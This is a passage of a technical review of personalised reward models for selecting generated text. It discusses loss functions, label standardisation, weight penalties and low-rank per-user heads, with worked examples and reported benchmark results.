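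Their explanation for the fall in inversions does concern the weights within one user's data. Noisy labels receive a high σ² and so have less influence on μ, which should keep the model from learning accidental patterns. This works when some labels are noisier than others. Suppose half of the labels for puns have a noise standard deviation of 0.05 and the other half 0.20. An average that weights each label by 1/σ² is then as accurate as a plain average of about 4.5 times as many labels. The noise in ROUGE labels may well vary too, because some articles allow many headlines and others have one obvious choice.

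The correlation of 0.73 between predicted variance and error does not confirm this explanation. The error can be large because the label is noisy or because the model has not yet learned a pattern it could learn, and the variance rises in both cases.

### When hard examples lose their influence

Training with a Gaussian loss, where the network predicts a variance as well as a mean, can leave predictions flat. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on a sine curve, y = 0.4·sin(2πx), with noise of only 0.01. The network fitted the curve within 100,000 updates when trained with squared error, but with the Gaussian loss part of its prediction was still flat after ten million.

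They trace the failure to a cycle:

1. The network starts with a nearly straight line through the curve and a variance that matches the errors.
2. It begins to fit one part of the curve, and the predicted variance falls there.
3. The lower variance gives that part more weight, so its fit improves further.
4. The remaining parts keep a high variance and a low weight, and progress there almost stops.

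In this example, the typical error is 0.01 where the fit is good and about 0.28 where the prediction is flat. A point in the good region therefore has about 800 times the weight of a point in the flat region.

The same cycle could affect a reward model for Ben. If plain headlines are easy to score and puns are hard, the model could give all the puns a high variance and almost the same mean. Their scores would then be nearly constant where Ben's choice matters. Seitzer and colleagues saw something similar when they trained networks to predict how an object moves. The examples with high predicted variance were the most important ones, because they captured physical interactions.

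Their correction, called β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2b), treated as a fixed number during the update. (They write the exponent b as β.) The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2 − 2b).

At b = 0, this is the ordinary Gaussian loss. At b = 1, every example has equal weight in the mean's gradient, as with squared error. In the sine example, the well-fitted region's 800-fold advantage shrinks to about 28-fold at b = 0.5, the value they recommend starting with.

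They also compared the losses on 12 standard regression datasets. Squared error had the best accuracy, or statistically tied for the best, on all 12, compared with 5 for the Gaussian loss, 7 for b = 0.5 and 9 for b = 1. On two robotics tasks, b = 0.5 had slightly lower average errors than squared error, and the ordinary Gaussian loss had much larger ones.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* that a variance-head model should be compared with the same network without its variance head, trained with squared error. The Gaussian loss matched the best accuracy on only one of 11 datasets. On the yacht dataset, the typical error rose from 0.023 to 0.657 standard deviations of the label.

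Two changes to the training of the variance-head network guarantee exactly the same means as squared error, while the network still learns a variance. The first removes the factor 1/σ² from the mean's gradient, and the second stops the variance head from altering the features it shares with the mean. A reward model trained this way would select the same candidates as one trained with squared error, so the method adds an estimate of uncertainty but cannot improve best-of-n selection by the mean.

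*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) reviews these and other corrections and reports that most of them need extra tuning and often make the predicted mean less accurate, with the method of Stirn and colleagues as the exception.

A further problem with this loss is that a highly flexible network may reproduce every training label exactly. The errors then go to zero, σ² can shrink towards zero too, and ½ ln σ² falls without limit. *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025) discusses why the objective is then ill-posed. Zhang and He avoid the extreme case by keeping σ² between 0.0001 and 0.5. Penalising the network's weights can cause the opposite error. According to *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023), even a tiny amount of regularisation on the mean pushes such a model towards a constant prediction, with the variance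 accounting for everything else.

Other results support Zhang and He. *Halo* (2026) reports that learning a variance improved the point predictions of forecasting models. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found the Gaussian loss more accurate than squared error in a physics application. The Gaussian loss can therefore help or harm the predicted mean, depending on the data and the training. It came with a large improvement in the five writing tasks, so the vicious cycle evidently did not dominate there.

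### Removing the prompt's level from the labels

The plain model had mostly learned which headline prompts were easy. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make a simpler change that removes this information from the labels before training. They subtract the average label of each candidate pool and divide the result by the pool's standard deviation.

Suppose two pools have these labels:

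| Request | A | B | C | D | Standardised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram headline | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Soup recipe | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

A model could account for 87% of the variance in the original labels by giving every headline 0.13 and every recipe 0.55, without ranking any two headlines or any two recipes. The same strategy accounts for none of the variance in the standardised labels.

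Subtracting the average removes the prompt's level, which best-of-n selection ignores anyway. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every pool count equally. Without the division, the recipes contribute 25 times as much within-pool variance as the headlines, and a wrong choice among the recipes also matters more to the user. The division can also magnify noise. If four headlines differ in ROUGE by 0.001 because of one chance word, their standardised labels are as far apart as those of four very different recipes. Subtracting the average alone, or setting a lower limit on the standard deviation, would avoid this.

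Removing the prompt's level from squared error may help little if the model has plenty of data. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment, it made the ordering of pairs only slightly more accurate. A per-user model trained on fewer than 100 articles might gain more, but nobody seems to have tested this on the users whose models collapsed.

### Pairwise and margin losses

A pairwise loss on two candidates from the same pool also does not depend on the prompt's level. However, it treats a pair labelled 0.40 and 0.70 the same as a pair labelled 0.40 and 0.41 unless it accounts for the size of the gap.

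Ma and colleagues found that squared error, pairwise losses and listwise losses, which use the order of a whole pool, performed about equally well. Their model is a small network that takes as input the language model's internal states for the prompt, the user's history and the candidate. It has no per-user weights, so the result may not carry over to per-user adapters. The result still suggests that the exact loss matters less once the training data focus on differences within a pool. The large effect that Zhang and He attribute to the Gaussian loss could partly reflect labels that still contained the prompt's level.

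A margin loss pushes near-constant scores apart, but only if the order is right more often than wrong. Suppose the better candidate leads by g in a share p of pairs and trails by g in the rest, with g below the margin m. The average loss is

p(m − g) + (1 − p)(m + g) = m − (2p − 1)g.

If p is above one half, say 0.6, widening all the gaps between scores lowers the loss but doesn't change which responses are selected. Training improves selection only when it corrects the order of the scores. If p is 0.4, widening the gaps raises the loss, and the model can reduce it by making the scores more alike. A margin loss can therefore itself produce near-constant scores for a user whose taste the model gets wrong.

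Margins can also filter out weak evidence. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write a critique and a score for each answer. One version rewards a score for a preferred answer only if it exceeds a typical score for the rejected answer by a chosen margin. The researchers also removed pairs that annotators had rated as only slightly different, which helped to cut the dataset from over 40,000 examples to about 21,000. For one person with a few dozen comparisons, discarding a similar share would leave very little data to train on.

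### Where a weight penalty pulls the scores

Regularisation can also act on the weights directly. Take a user head with score w·φ, and suppose the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1 in the user's data. Let ŵ be the weights that fit the user's labels best. The average squared error is then a constant plus ‖w − ŵ‖². With a penalty towards zero, training minimises

‖w − ŵ‖² + λ‖w‖², which gives w = ŵ / (1 + λ).

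All the weights shrink by the same factor, so the scores move closer together but keep their order.

With a penalty towards the population's weights w₀, training minimises

‖w − ŵ‖² + λ‖w − w₀‖², which gives w = (ŵ + λw₀) / (1 + λ).

This is a weighted average of the user's weights and everyone's, so it can change the order. Suppose Ben's labels give weights of 3 for playfulness and 1 for brevity, while the population's weights are −2 and 3. With λ = 1, the penalty towards zero gives (1.5, 0.5) and the penalty towards the population gives (0.5, 2):

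| Headline | Playfulness | Brevity | No penalty | Towards zero | Towards the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −2.5 |

Ben gets his pun, C, when there is no penalty or when the penalty pulls towards zero, but he gets the plain headline, A, when the penalty pulls towards the population.

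Whether that is a mistake depends on how reliable ŵ is. As before, δ is the difference between Ben's true weights and the population's, and the error in ŵ is about E = dσ²/k for d weights and k labels with noise variance σ². The penalised weights have an expected squared error of

(E + λ²‖δ‖²) / (1 + λ)²,

which is smallest at λ = E/‖δ‖². At that setting, the error is E‖δ‖² / (E + ‖δ‖²), which is lower than both the error from using ŵ alone and the error from using the population's weights.

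In the earlier example with eight weights and noise 100 times the personal signal, personal weights needed 800 labels to match the error of the population's weights. With the best penalty, their error is lower at any number of labels, by 6% with 50 labels, 20% with 200 and 50% with 800. In practice, nobody knows δ, so a developer has to choose λ on held-out data, and a poor choice can cancel these gains.

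The penalty towards zero is harmless only if the features have equal variance and are uncorrelated. For uncorrelated features with variance v, it multiplies each weight by v/(v + λ). If playfulness has a variance of 1 and brevity 0.25, λ = 1 changes Ben's weights for them from (3, 1) to (1.5, 0.2). Under the original weights, a headline with playfulness 0 and brevity 1 scores 1 and beats one with playfulness 0.2 and brevity 0, which scores 0.6. Under the new weights, the first headline scores 0.2 and loses to the second, which scores 0.3. Rescaling the features to equal variance before training prevents this distortion, but correlated features can still cause others.

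Weight decay probably explains little of the collapse in the five writing tasks. Zhang and He set it to 0.01 for all their reward models. At each update, AdamW shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times 0.01. Over the plain headline model's 1,500 updates, this shrinks each weight by about 0.15% in total.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

The two changes that Stirn and colleagues make can also work as an experiment, because each switches off one way in which a variance head can affect the mean:

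| Training | Weight of each example for μ | Variance head shapes the shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Equal | No |
| Gaussian loss, no variance gradient to shared features | 1/σ² | No |
| Gaussian loss, equal weights for the mean | Equal | Yes |
| Full Gaussian loss | 1/σ² | Yes |

The second version should match the full Gaussian loss if the gain comes from down-weighting noisy labels, while the third should match it instead if the gain comes from predicting the variance, which may improve the network's features. A fifth version, with squared error on labels centred within each pool, would show how much of the gain comes from ignoring prompt difficulty.

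All five versions need the same number of updates and the same effort in tuning their learning rates. Each should be trained with and without the margin term, and the term's weight should be tuned separately for each loss. Early stopping should use a separate set of prompts, and no evaluation prompt should have candidates in the training data. If squared error then does as well as the full Gaussian loss, the original difference came from the training settings or the data split.

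The results should include each user's within-prompt correlation and recovery, since the overall correlation stayed at 0.916 while recovery rose from 27% to 50%. The experiment would also need little compute. Zhang and He measured a training time of 19 milliseconds per sample on one H100 GPU. If that is the time for one pass, 15 passes through 2,400 candidates would take about 11 minutes. Training ten versions for each of the 30 headline users would then take a little over two days, plus the time for tuning.

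## A small personal head on shared features

A reward model trained only on Ben's labels has to learn everything from them, including tastes he shares with most readers. Several designs instead learn the features of an answer from many users and fit only a short list of weights, the user head, for each person. The score of answer y to prompt x for user u is then

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u.

Here e(x, y) is an embedding, often a list of 4,096 numbers that a frozen language model computes from the prompt and the answer. All users share the matrix V, which turns those numbers into K features. The head w_u holds user u's K weights.

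Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, tried values of K from 2 to 50. With K = 8 and the 643 PRISM participants they trained on, V has 32,768 weights and the heads have 5,144 in total, eight for each participant. Zhang and He trained millions of weights for each user.

Training adjusts V and the heads together to make everyone's recorded choices as probable as possible. Because V and w_u multiply each other, this search can get stuck. Shenfeld and colleagues warn that it can end with user vectors that carry no information. They therefore start from a singular value decomposition of a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. This standard method finds the few patterns that best explain the table. They also penalise large heads. Leaving out either step made the results less stable.

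Such a table needs several users to judge the same pairs. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models imitate users until each prompt had 50 judgements. Their PRISM results therefore reflect simulated preferences as well as real ones.

### Placing a new user

Suppose V produces two features, playfulness and brevity, and training has given Ana the head (−2, 0.5) and Ben the head (3, 1). The tram headlines then get these scores:

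| Headline | Playfulness | Brevity | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 2.5 | −2 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | −4 |

Ana gets A and Ben gets C. A third journalist, Carla, now joins and makes two comparisons. She prefers C to A, and A to D. The differences in features are (2, −1) and (0, 2), so the system keeps V fixed and looks for the head (w₁, w₂) that minimises

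−log σ(2w₁ − w₂) − log σ(2w₂) + ½(w₁² + w₂²).

The last term penalizes large weights. Without it there would be no minimum, because doubling a head that explains both choices always lowers the loss. With it, the best head is about (0.60, 0.36), and the four headlines score −0.24, −0.36, 0.60 and −0.96, so Carla gets the pun. The calculation is quick and has a single solution, but a head fitted on so few labels can easily point in the wrong direction.

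Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which pairs to ask the user about. For a pair with feature difference Δ, they compute ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, where the matrix H adds up the information from the user's earlier answers and the penalty. A high value means the user's score gap for the pair is still uncertain. For Carla, the value is 3.2 for C against D, 2.3 for C against A, which she has already judged, and 0.6 for B against D, so the system would ask about C and D next. In the researchers' tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

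Bose and colleagues fit new users in the same way but require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Ana's negative weight for playfulness would break this rule, so V would need a separate feature for seriousness. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* reports how the rule affects prediction accuracy for simulated users with opposing tastes. With a single feature, constrained heads predicted 50.9% of choices, compared with 89.0% for unconstrained heads. With two features, the constrained heads reached 88.8%.

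### When the head's scores are still nearly constant

The gap between a user's scores for two candidates is the user's head multiplied by the difference between the candidates' features. The gap is small if the head is close to zero or if the candidates barely differ in the features the user cares about.

If the penalty in Carla's example were 100 times stronger, her head would shrink to about (0.01, 0.005) and her scores would all lie between −0.015 and 0.01. C would still come first, so the shrinkage alone would not change which response she gets.

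Scores can also be nearly identical because the candidates are too similar. Suppose Ben cared only about playfulness, with the head (3, 0), and the language model offered him four plain headlines, each with a playfulness of −1. Every headline would score −3. More labels from Ben would not change this, but adding a headline with a pun would give the pool a different score.

Equal scores are a mistake if Ben would choose between those plain headlines by something V does not measure, such as alliteration, because a head cannot express a taste that the features leave out. Barreto and colleagues found signs of this when they fitted heads on the features of a global reward model. With ten comparisons per simulated user, these heads were no more accurate than the global model. Only heads on features trained with the users' identities reached the 70% accuracy described earlier. The features therefore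 have to come from training that distinguishes between people.

The heads of Bose and colleagues have weights that add up to 1, so the weights cannot all shrink to zero, which rules out one cause of near-constant scores. But if training makes all K features alike, every such head gives almost the same score, and the model is user-blind.

### Reported accuracy for new users

Daiwei Chen and colleagues proposed PAL in 2024. It represents each user as a point in a space of answers and prefers answers close to that point. The point is a mixture of learned prototypes, so a new user needs only the mixing weights. *CoPL* draws on the preferences of users who made similar choices. *P-GenRM* writes a scoring scheme for each user in words, so it has no personal weights to fit. Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF, and "reward features" refers to the design by Barreto and colleagues.

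| Design | Fitted for a new user | Labels | Accuracy | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 2 to 50 weights | 9 | 93% to 96% | Mixtures of ten reward models |
| LoRe | 2 to 50 weights | 50 | 66% to 67% | Annotators of Reddit summaries |
| PReF | A few weights | 10 | 83% | Simulated by language models |
| PAL | Mixing weights | 10 | 59% | Simulated by language models |
| Reward features | 32 weights | 10 | About 70% | Simulated by a formula |
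| *P-GenRM* | None | 3 | 73% | Visitors to Chatbot Arena |

*CoPL* has no row because, as noted earlier, its test mainly required identifying a user's group.

The rows differ more in the users tested than in model design. The 93% to 96% result comes from PersonalLLM's artificial users, whose mixing weights are non-negative and add up to 1, exactly as LoRe assumes. A pooled model already predicted 86% to 93% of the same choices.

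On the Reddit summaries, which were rated by real annotators, LoRe's advantage over the pooled model shrank as the pooled model improved with more training data. With 100 examples from each of 20 training annotators, LoRe scored 66.2% for new annotators and the pooled model scored 60.0%. With 150 examples from each, the scores were 66.7% and 64.3%.

More features allow finer distinctions but need more labels. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little gain beyond six features on the partly simulated PRISM data with 40 labels per user.

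The benefit of extra answers can also depend on the model's design. In a comparison of designs, PReF kept improving up to 20 answers, while variational preference learning scored 78% with five and 80% with both ten and 20. PAL reached only 61% with 20.

Bose and colleagues also report 71.0% accuracy for new PRISM participants with about four examples each, ten percentage points above a pooled model, but this figure now looks doubtful. According to *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the released code stored the chosen answer as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its formatting. In that paper's replication, correcting this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the level of the reward model that supplied the embeddings.

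Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published numbers. The size of the effect is unclear, because a pooled model trained on the same data could have used the same formatting clue but scored only 61%. The reported accuracy was identical for known and new PRISM participants, which is consistent with a clue unrelated to the user. The bug also made the learned features collapse onto a single direction, the failure that leaves constrained heads unable to distinguish between users.

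### What users share and where they differ

The same paper found no benefit from personal differences on PRISM or Community Alignment, but the part of the head that all users share did improve predictions. On Community Alignment, it predicted 66.6% of the choices of 60 people whose data was not used to train it, versus 63.8% for the general reward model that supplied the embeddings.

LoRe did worse than that general model on the corrected Community Alignment data, by about three percentage points with five or more features. It ordered 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only about 61% of new ones. With a single feature, it nearly matched the general model. The extra features apparently let it memorise the training pairs.

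The researchers tried to identify the qualities behind the shared taste by having a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, such as confidence, and measuring the direction of that difference in the embeddings. The population's direction aligned more than chance with seven of eleven qualities, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency, but the alignments were weak, with cosines below 0.08. They also depended on which language model wrote the pairs. When a second model wrote pairs from the same prompts, its direction for repetition was partly opposite to the first model's.

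The rankings were much more stable than the directions. Two estimates of the population's direction, fitted separately on two halves of 941 users, had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. Two heads can therefore have very different weights and still select mostly the same answers, so comparing Ana's and Ben's weights can't replace the test of exchanging users.

A test with 60 simulated users checked whether the method could find strong personal tastes. At least two users disagreed about the better answer for 37% of the distinct pairs. On one split of the data, users' own heads predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. Even with such clear differences, only about half of the fitted directions were closer to their own user's true direction than to any other user's.

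### A small ranker with no weights per user

The small ranking network from the previous section has no personal head. Ma and colleagues tested it on nine datasets in three groups: short texts (headlines, paper titles and tweets), long answers to questions on three topics, and explanations of why a product or place on Amazon, Yelp or Google suits a user.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 64 candidates per prompt, with some of the user's history or a summary of it in the prompt. Quality was measured by ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE that accounts for word order, against a reference text for that user. On all nine datasets, the oracle selector's result kept improving up to 64 candidates, so the pool contained suitable answers, at least by this measure.

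Four general reward models mostly failed to find them, although they received the same user information. The table shows how much of the oracle's gain the best of the four captured from 64 candidates:

| Group | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, titles, tweets | 4% | 2% | 8% |
| Questions on art, lifestyle, society | −5% | −5% | 0% |
| Explanations for Amazon, Yelp, Google | 23% | 6% | 11% |

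On questions about art and lifestyle, the answers chosen by even the best model scored slightly worse than a single random answer. On paper titles, the ROUGE-L of InternLM2-Reward's choices fell by 0.038 as the pool grew from one candidate to 64. These models learned to prefer generally good answers, and most of the candidates were already fluent and on topic.

The ranker joins the language model's final hidden states (its internal representations) for the prompt, the profile and the candidate, each a list of 3,584 numbers. The ranker has 2.8 million weights and is trained to output a single score that matches the candidate's standardised ROUGE-L.

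As with the decoders described earlier, the profile can change the ranking only through the network's nonlinear layers, though it may still leave the ranking unchanged.

The ranker beat the best of the four general models by 0.010 to 0.048 ROUGE-L on all nine datasets. Its size hardly mattered, since results differed by at most 0.006 between versions with one million and 30 million weights. The largest version captured 12% to 66% of the oracle's gain.

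Ma and colleagues also trained one of the general models, with eight billion weights, on the same kind of labels. It beat the ranker on every dataset and achieved 22% to 70% of the oracle's gain. This is the fairer comparison, because both models were trained on the measure used to evaluate them. The ranker still achieved 45% to 94% of the larger model's gain.

Its scoring was about 10,000 times faster, assuming the hidden states are already available. The experiments computed them in a separate pass, but a system could save them during generation instead.

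### The ranker's own measure as the judge

The ranker was trained on ROUGE-L, so testing on ROUGE-L favours it over the four general models. Ma and colleagues therefore also scored the selected answers with BLEU, which was not used in training. The ranker still came first on all nine datasets, and on the three sets of explanations it led the best general model by 20% to 64%. The same candidate scored best on both measures in only 12% to 37% of pools, so the ranker had learned more than how to pick answers that score well on ROUGE-L.

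BLEU is a limited check, however, because it also counts words shared with the same reference. Neither measure shows whether a person would prefer the selected answer. The paper describes all the references as the users' own writing, but the question dataset has no reference answers, only lists of what a good answer should cover. The references used for it came from a separate benchmark, and people who ask a question do not normally write the answer.

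### Six personal methods and another user's head

On the three sets of explanations, Ma and colleagues compared their ranker with six methods that use labelled examples from each user. They built the labels from ROUGE-L on up to eight of the user's earlier interactions. The table shows the ROUGE-L of the answer selected from 64 candidates:

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker with no personal weights | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
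| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Variational preference learning | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| SynthesizeMe | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

GPO, a small network that takes the user's labelled examples and the candidate as input, performed best, by a margin of about 0.005. The ranker matched variational preference learning and beat the remaining methods. SynthesizeMe, which writes a description of the user and prompts a language model to judge, achieved only 1% to 2% of the oracle's gain.

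The researchers then gave each user another user's fitted weights or examples. For every trained method, including their own ranker, the ROUGE-L of the selected answers changed by at most 0.0008. On Amazon, the ranker gains roughly 0.07 over a random candidate, so using the right person's information accounts for about 1% of that gain. (The selected answers may have changed more often, without a benefit on average.)

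According to Ma and colleagues, the profile in the prompt had already personalised the candidates, and the selector only had to recognise which one was closest to the user's text. The selectors may instead have learned what reference texts in each dataset generally look like, such as their usual length and phrasing. Training the ranker without the profile would help test this. Either way, the improvement over general reward models came almost entirely from something the users had in common, as it did with the population's direction on Community Alignment.

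### From preference accuracy to better answers

Evaluations of most of the designs above measure how often the model orders two answers correctly, but a user receives one generated answer. Rezk and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on preference pairs poorly predicted the quality of personalised generation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), from a team that overlaps with Ma and colleagues, reports a strong link between accuracy on its pairs and best-of-16 results.

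The two findings are compatible because the systems use the scores differently. Rezk and colleagues studied guided decoding, in which the reward model influences the text as the language model writes it. Best-of-n selection scores only finished answers.

Ma and colleagues also built a guided version of their ranker, which has to judge unfinished text. When the language model's next-token prediction is uncertain, the system calculates which change to the hidden state would most increase the ranker's score. It converts that change into a bonus or penalty for every possible next token, adds this to the language model's own token scores and picks the token with the highest total. A headline that starts with "Tram" could become a pun or stay plain, and a ranker that always recognises the better finished headline may be unable to predict which kind will follow.

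The same ranker produced very different results when it guided decoding and when it selected among finished answers. On headlines, guided decoding scored 0.136, below the 0.144 of a single random candidate, although best-of-n selection with the ranker improved on that candidate. On tweets, guided decoding scored 0.426 and beat the 0.412 of best-of-64. On most datasets, it did about as well as best-of-n with one to four candidates. The ranker's accuracy on finished answers cannot explain these differences, because the ranker was the same. The decoding method may explain part of the result on tweets, since the guided system always took the top-scoring token, while the best-of-n candidates were sampled randomly.

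Further evidence suggests that accuracy carries over more readily to best-of-n selection. Barreto and colleagues used heads fitted on 30 comparisons to select from up to 40 answers by two language models. By the simulated users' own scores, the personal selections beat those of a global reward model, and they won more often as the pool grew. The result is more convincing because the answers came from different language models than the training data, but the simulated users' tastes followed a simple formula.

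With fewer than ten answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues improved preference prediction by 10% to 15% over a global model on both of their datasets. They used best-of-n on one dataset, and the rate at which a language model judge preferred the personalised answer to a standard one rose by over 25%. On the other, they steered the text during generation, and the rate rose by about 10%. The datasets and language models also differed, so the larger gain only hints at an advantage for best-of-n.

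High accuracy does not guarantee good selection. LoRe had the highest accuracy in the tests by Bose and colleagues, but in the comparison of six methods its selections were worse than those of PAL and variational preference learning on all three datasets. The formatting bug and the change of data may explain some of that reversal. For a best-of-n system, accuracy is most informative when the test pairs come from the same kind of pool the system selects from, as in an audit. For guided decoding, no other measure is a good substitute for evaluating the generated text.

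### Examples in the prompt

A developer can also skip the reward model and put examples from the user into the language model's prompt. Rezk and colleagues found that this worked better than reward-guided generation for language models with three billion parameters or more. Smaller models presumably make less use of the examples. Because they compared prompting with reward-guided generation, the result doesn't show that prompting beats best-of-n selection.

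Written instructions seem to be less effective than fitted weights in at least one setting. Shenfeld and colleagues used PRISM participants' descriptions of how they wanted a chatbot to behave as prompts, and a language model judge preferred the resulting responses to standard ones 61.9% of the time. With PReF, the figure was 76.7% after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. But many of the preferences used to train PReF came from language models imitating the participants, which probably gave it an advantage because the judge was also a language model.

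A language model can also use examples of a user's choices to judge answers instead of writing them. Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a user's choices and asked them to predict another, and both performed at chance level. Those models date from 2024, and the simulated users had unusual tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs, that a reader might not guess from ten examples. GPO's lead among the six methods shows that a network trained specifically to use such examples can do well.

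Most of the best-of-n results for personal writing already combine prompting with selection. Zhang and He put the user's past texts into the prompt before sampling, as did Ma and colleagues for headlines, titles and tweets. If the examples work well, a personal head can make less difference. If the prompt includes enough of Ben's old headlines, all four candidates for the tram story may be puns. His weight for playfulness then adds nearly the same amount to every score, and he gets a pun whichever candidate wins.
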